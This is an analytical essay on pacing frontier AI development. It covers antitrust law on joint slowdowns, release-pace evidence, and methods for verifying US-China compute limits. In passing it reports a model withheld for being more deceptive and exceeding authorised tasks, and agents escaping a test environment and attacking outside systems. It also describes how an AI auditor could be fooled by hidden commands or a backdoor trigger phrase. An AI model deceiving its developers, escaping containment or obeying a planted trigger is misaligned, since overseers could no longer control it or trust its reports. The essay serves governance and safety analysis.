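US courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, so the companies cannot defend it by showing that their prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors, including most technical standards, by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

Two hypothetical agreements illustrate the difference between a standard and a limit on output. In the first, which looks like a standard, companies agree not to sell a model until an independent laboratory finds that it will not help anyone build a biological weapon. A company that solves the problem in a week can start selling in a week, and the companies still compete to pass the test sooner and with a better model. In the second, which looks like a limit on output, companies agree to release no more than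 one major model a year. This holds back careful companies as much as careless ones and does not necessarily have anything to do with safety.

The European Commission similarly distinguished joint minimums from joint upper limits in the diesel case. Amodei's second step includes both. Common safety standards resemble joint minimums, while a limit on the rate of progress is closer to a joint upper limit, unless it applies only to progress that no one has checked.

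Calling an agreement a standard does not protect it from antitrust law. A test that no model could pass for a year would have the same effect as a one-year ban, and incumbents could write a test that only their own models could pass. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring from antitrust liability after it had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipes out of the association's model electrical code. A private standard is easier to defend if independent experts set it on technical grounds, newcomers can meet it, and each company decides for itself what to do with the test results.

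A good purpose does not make an agreement to limit competition legal. The Supreme Court ruled on this in 1978, in a case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that making an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. AI companies that slowed down together could therefore lose an antitrust case even if they were right about the danger.

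They would do better to argue that a standard helps competition, for example because customers buy more AI when they can trust it. Huang came close to this argument at the White House when he said that "Safety is how trust is earned", as Basu reports.

The president's approval does not create an exemption either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and it held that tacit approval from government officials would not have made this legal. The White House's approval of the accord's regular meetings therefore gives them no immunity. If Congress ordered the companies to slow down, they could obey without making an agreement with each other. The law also protects companies that jointly ask for such an order. The subscribers accept this and say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

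### Is a waiver the answer?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

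Guidance could help with the easier cases. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and it could say that sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is acceptable. But its opinion does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. A narrow waiver could protect companies from such suits. It could cover talks about specified dangers, require a government observer and a public record, and exclude prices, customers and release dates. This would protect cooperation on standards while leaving any agreement on speed to Congress.

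The route is no easier in Europe. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, it has created lenient treatment for only one kind of standard agreed between competitors, sustainability standards.

### Does a slower race protect the leaders?

Critics also object that pacing would favor the companies already in front. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, and it already did the kind of testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. A common speed limit would also tend to keep rivals in their current order. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for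 safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

The objection identifies a real motive, but some facts don't fit it well. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to invite METR in before its rivals had let in anyone. OpenAI and SpaceXAI also endorsed a plan that would supposedly keep them in their current positions, although endorsing it required little of them. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. According to Stanton, Amodei then warned in his November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to do so.

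Whether the plan would be good for people outside the companies matters more than its author's motives. Customers lose something if better models arrive later. But suppose the slowdown costs each subscriber $60, as in the example above, and a disaster would cost each of them $10,000. The slowdown is then worth it to them if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. People who don't subscribe would share that benefit and lose less. This is the best reply to the charge of collusion, because a price cartel gives its customers nothing in return for higher prices. That reply holds only if the companies use the time for safety, so the evaluators matter more to the public than the promises do.

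It also leaves open who should decide. The companies that profit from AI would estimate the danger, choose the speed and judge the results. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments. The assembly would have a better claim than four chief executives to speak for the people at risk, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

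### Did anything slow down?

New model releases showed no general slowdown in the 12 weeks after Amodei's essay. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Amodei had called for a slowdown because of the same process.

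Releases are a late indicator, though, because a model that reached customers in October had probably been in development for months. A decision made in September might not affect releases until 2027. Companies can also pace themselves and still release models often, if each model is safe enough.

A better measure would track progress inside the laboratories. In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developers train it for particular tasks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slower decline.

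This supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, and suggests that it did so before the summer. It is weaker evidence about what happened after September, because METR's comparison treats all of 2026 as one period. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the essay. Even if OpenAI had cut its speed in half, the loss would still have been falling three and a half times as fast as it used to. The data also come from one company, and a model's skill at predicting text is only a rough guide to what it can do. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, which shows neither the acceleration nor a slowdown.

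The clearest delay was to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. According to the newspaper, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released its successor in November, so customers waited only weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

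OpenAI had also stopped some of its training. Its agents had escaped from a secure test environment again, and on 26 September Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time.

### Restraint together and restraint alone

OpenAI appears to have decided alone to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause training. It had reasons to hold the model back whatever its competitors did. A deceptive model could harm its customers and expose it to lawsuits, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked outside systems. The company judged the model by its own standards rather than by a limit agreed with other companies. It did not wait for anyone else to delay a model, and Meta did not put off its October launch in return. The training pause followed an escape from OpenAI's own test environment.

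They still matter, and they may have been partly connected to the September exchange. Altman had said that pacing was a main topic inside OpenAI in the weeks before the essay, so concern about safety could have led both to his reply and to the delay. Shelving a model is also easier for a company that expects its strongest rivals to be careful. If Altman believed Amodei, he had less reason to fear that Anthropic would use those weeks to pull far ahead, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this influenced the decision.

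The September exchange had a clearer effect on evaluators' access. Anthropic made a promise, OpenAI matched it within a day, and both had signed up evaluators by mid-November. The two rivals reciprocated transparency rather than restraint. Parekh writes that in June the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. These restrictions held back both companies' products more visibly than anything the companies later did for each other.

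The distinction also affects the lawsuit, because a company that delays a model for its own reasons has made no agreement and section 1 does not apply. To win damages, the subscribers would have to show both that the companies agreed and that customers got less as a result. Evidence that pacing had worked would help their case, and the companies could defend themselves with evidence that everyone had kept racing. The companies therefore have a legal reason to describe every delay as their own decision, even though rivals deciding whether to hold back need to know which delays depend on what they do.

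METR could help tell the two apart, since it has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. It would need to record when each company changed its training plans and what reasons it gave at the time. If one company's delay regularly led the other to relax its own schedule, that would be evidence of joint restraint. But much of that record would be confidential, and both companies can redact what METR publishes.

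## Checking limits on AI between the United States and China

METR can examine Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access. Nobody has similar access to laboratories in both the United States and China, and neither government would trust the other's account of how fast its developers are moving. In September, Amodei proposed that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments have started talking but have not agreed on any limit that an inspector could check.

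### A hotline, a dialogue and no limit

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

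If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick warning over the hotline might persuade Chinese officials that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. But the warning would also reveal what the agents can do, so a government might hesitate to send it, much as the laboratories in Ding's model hesitate to publish what they find. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

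The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump spoke in favour of cooperation on superintelligence, but on the same day he opposed global rules that might constrain it (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

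The most specific result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent announced it in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because an officer who approves an AI's plan in two seconds may leave the same record as one who studies it for an hour. The agreement also does nothing to slow AI development, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips.

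AI workers had already asked for tools that could support a stronger agreement. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the signatories included senior executives at competing companies. The software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. The statement does not name the tools, but countries could hardly pace research together without some way to check each other.

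### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement might limit the computing power used to train one model, or the amount developers spend on AI research. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, which data centres hold them, how large each training run is and how much computing goes to research. They would also have to look for secret sites.

Chips are the best place to start checking limits on AI because they are hard to make and easy to count. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan produce a large share of the most advanced chips. But nobody outside China has a full list of the chips already there. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Huawei also makes its own chips, and Chinese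 companies have rented computing power abroad.

A large training run is easier to detect than automated research, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and exchange huge amounts of data. When AI agents write code for the next model, their chips do much the same work as when they answer customers' questions, so an inspector who measures electricity use and network traffic may not be able to tell which they are doing. This is a problem for the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who want to pace automated research.

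The larger a secret site is, the more it matters. Ten thousand chips like Nvidia's H100 would use about 14 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 12,000 American homes. At a typical speed, they would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a model counts as frontier under California's main AI safety law. A site with 100,000 chips could do it in a month but would use 140 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

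Small sites become more dangerous as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the site with 10,000 chips could get the same result in about five weeks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that in the long run developers will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A cap on computing power therefore gains time, but it has to be lowered every year to keep its effect.

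### From satellite pictures to training records

Satellites can already find the largest sites. Epoch AI uses satellite pictures and public records to estimate the size of data centres. Power lines and cooling equipment take a long time to install, so outsiders may notice a large site months before it opens. Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work, so a secret site that used them would be easier to find. Inspectors could still miss a small site inside an existing factory.

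The next step is to count chips. Each country would declare its chips by serial number, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips. These checks could reveal within a day that a chip had moved or stopped responding, but not what it was computing.

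Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the computing itself in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and later researchers have built on it. It works in five steps:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that changes whenever the model does.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the program and intermediate versions of the model.
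3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer matches each fingerprint to a training run it has declared.
5. Inspectors repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the records are genuine, and add up the computing power it used.

If a secret run occupied one declared chip in a hundred, 300 random checks would again have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. However, the chips would need software that their owner cannot alter. Repeating a calculation on different chips can also give slightly different results, so some cheating could go undetected.

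Other designs would monitor the chips continuously. Devices on the cables between chips could detect the heavy traffic of a large training run within days. A more ambitious design from 2025, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a guard processor next to each AI chip in a sealed case. This processor blocks forbidden computations, and the chip stops working if anyone opens the case. The design could prevent a breach of the limits rather than detect it later, but each country would have to be sure that the other could not use the guard processors to switch off its computers.

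Export controls make built-in monitoring harder to introduce. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip China can buy. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built up their own supply. American designers could add monitoring features to the chips they sell to China, but not to Huawei's. The controls that preserve the American lead may therefore reduce the number of chips in China that the United States could monitor this way.

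In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually combine six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A country that cheats would have to evade every method in use. For example, three independent methods that each catch half of all breaches would together catch 87.5 per cent. But the researchers found that some of the technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

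The table gives rough estimates for the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and power records** | Large data centres | Often before they open | In use |
| **Chip counts** | Missing chips | At the next visit | Possible now for declared chips |
| **Location checks** | Chips that have moved | Within a day | Early software exists |
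| **Devices on cables** | Large training runs at declared sites | Within days | Needs development and testing |
| **Training records** | Undeclared or oversized runs | Weeks after a visit | Needs secure chips |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret sites and forged records | Unpredictable | Possible now, but risky for the whistleblower |
| **AI auditors** | Forbidden research | Days after receiving records | Not ready for a treaty |

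### An auditor that gives one answer

The confidential AI auditor that Forethought describes could help verify limits on research, which are the hardest to check. Suppose the United States and China agree that no laboratory may use more than a fifth of its computing power for automated AI research. A laboratory's records would show whether it was complying, but they would also contain its best ideas.

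The two governments would choose an AI model that both could examine and install it on computers that both had checked, in a sealed room with no outside connection. The model would compare the laboratory's records with its chip logs and electricity use, then report one of three results: within the limit, over the limit or unable to tell. British and Norwegian scientists have built a much simpler device on the same principle, which measures a mock nuclear warhead and shows only a green or red light.

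A year of these short monthly answers can leak at most 19 bits of information, about as much as a computer uses to store two letters of text. But a rival would learn a great deal from a single yes to a badly chosen question, such as whether a laboratory has fully automated its research.

The auditor could fail even if the question were well chosen. The laboratory might forge its records, or hide commands to the auditor in them, as the winning cheat did in the negotiation contest. Whoever trained the auditor might have planted a backdoor, so that a particular phrase in the records always produced the answer "within the limit". Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such backdoors in language models can survive safety training.

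The computers are vulnerable too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from supposedly protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access to the machines, which a data centre's owner always has.

Two auditors, one trained by each country, would make a breach harder to hide but would also raise more false alarms. Suppose each auditor checks 50 laboratories every month and wrongly reports a breach in 1 per cent of audits. One auditor would raise about six false alarms a year, and two would raise about twelve. Human inspectors would have to investigate these before either government responded.

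The two countries could start by testing auditors on old models, where a leak would do little harm. Each country would hire people to forge records and tamper with the computers, and both countries would then compare how many attempts the auditors caught. The planned exchange of testing methods would be a good place to propose this.

### The case for racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, say the argument for racing rests on four assumptions: that artificial general intelligence is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters enormously who controls it, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety and could negotiate with China from a position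 of strength.

This view is most persuasive on enforcement. No court has authority over both countries, and when the United States caught Russia testing a banned missile, years of complaints did not make Russia stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to deter a major power. Better monitoring could show the United States that China was cheating, but that alone would not make China stop.

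A country that is far ahead may be able to enforce an agreement by threatening to restart its own work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. A training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about 14 months. If China secretly started such a run, the United States could discover it as late as the thirteenth month, start its own, and still finish first.

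That calculation compares only two sites. China could combine several data centres, find a more efficient method or steal an American model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot yet protect their models from the most capable foreign spies. Still, if the difference in capacity is anywhere near this large, the United States has more time to catch a breach of the limits than supporters of racing tend to assume.

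China has much less protection, because even if it detected American cheating immediately, it would not have the computing power to keep up. It therefore has a reason to refuse a freeze, as the Soviet Union did in 1964. A common cap might instead seem unfair to Americans. If no training run could use more than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, Horinger could grow by over 40 per cent before the cap affected it. A deal might need to give China something else, such as the shared knowledge in Stafford and Trager's model.

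Rendall and colleagues also question what the United States would do with its lead. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the country to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would prioritize safety and, like Katzke and Futerman, fear that an American monopoly could endanger democracy at home. Monitoring could help with part of this problem, because China would have less reason to panic if it could confirm that an American laboratory had slowed down to do safety work.

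### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risks of losing control of AI, misusing it or starting a nuclear war. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance, especially if the rival is only slightly behind or steals the model.

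These changes alone do not make restraint the better choice. A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So it can never do worse by racing. The argument therefore works only if a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back.

A calculation with the two researchers' payoffs shows why monitoring matters to this claim. If China had a 20 per cent chance of holding back when the United States raced, racing would be worth an average of 1.4 to the United States. Restraint would be worth more if it raised China's chance of holding back above 47 per cent. But if China cannot see what the United States is doing, American restraint cannot affect its choice, and racing is better unless China is certain to hold back. The researchers say only the order of their payoffs matters, so the 47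 per cent is an illustration, but the need for China to see American restraint does not depend on the exact numbers.

They also argue that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, and that this knowledge is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping work on a dangerous model.

It is harder to judge whether the two countries are already racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought they were not, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between the countries, and developers gave away many advanced models. Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. They suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat, and they cite the sale of H200 chips to China as evidence that the US government was not consistently racing either.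 The new chip restrictions in November weaken the evidence from those sales. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. Monitoring could help settle the question by showing how much computing power each country devotes to its most advanced models.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage its project. They could start by secretly damaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from rushing ahead. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend building large data centres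 far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This kind of deterrence has an advantage over a treaty, because each country can carry out its threat without a court or the other's consent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves study but doubt that it would last. Better methods and chips would eventually let developers work without huge data centres. If AI also made projects much harder to hack, countries could carry out their threats only with missiles, and a false report about one data centre could start a war. Deterrence also fails if a leader doesn't believe that a rival would attack.

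Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A good inspector might discover this, so inspections could make an attack more likely.

The effect of an inspection depends on how suspicious a country already is. Suppose it would lose 20 from retaliation if it attacked a rival, and 100 if the rival became dominant. It then attacks if it is more than 20 per cent sure that the rival is about to win. Suppose also that an inspection will leave it either 5 or 60 per cent sure. If it was 30 per cent sure beforehand, it would have attacked without an inspection, and the inspection cuts the chance of an attack to about 45 per cent. But if it was only 10 per cent sure, it would not have attacked,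 and the inspection creates a 9 per cent chance that it will. Monitoring is therefore safest when the countries have already agreed on a response short of an attack, such as a temporary shutdown while both sides investigate.

Inspectors could also learn how to attack a site. Confirming a large data centre's location would reveal little, since satellites can already see it. Details of its power supply, cooling and computer security would be much more useful to a saboteur. Inspectors who count chips don't need most of these details, and an AI auditor could check electricity records without passing them on.

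Even an auditor that gives only one answer reveals how close the race is if both countries have reached the same cap, because each then knows that the other is level. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they know they are level, although Fudenberg and Koh found that level rivals can hold back if each quickly learns what the other is doing. Quarterly inspections followed by two months of analysis and argument could take five months to expose a breach. In Gan's scenario, that is soon enough at the start of a pause if the follower has less computing power and needs 12 months to catch up, but too late if the two are evenly matched and the follower needs only 4.4 months.
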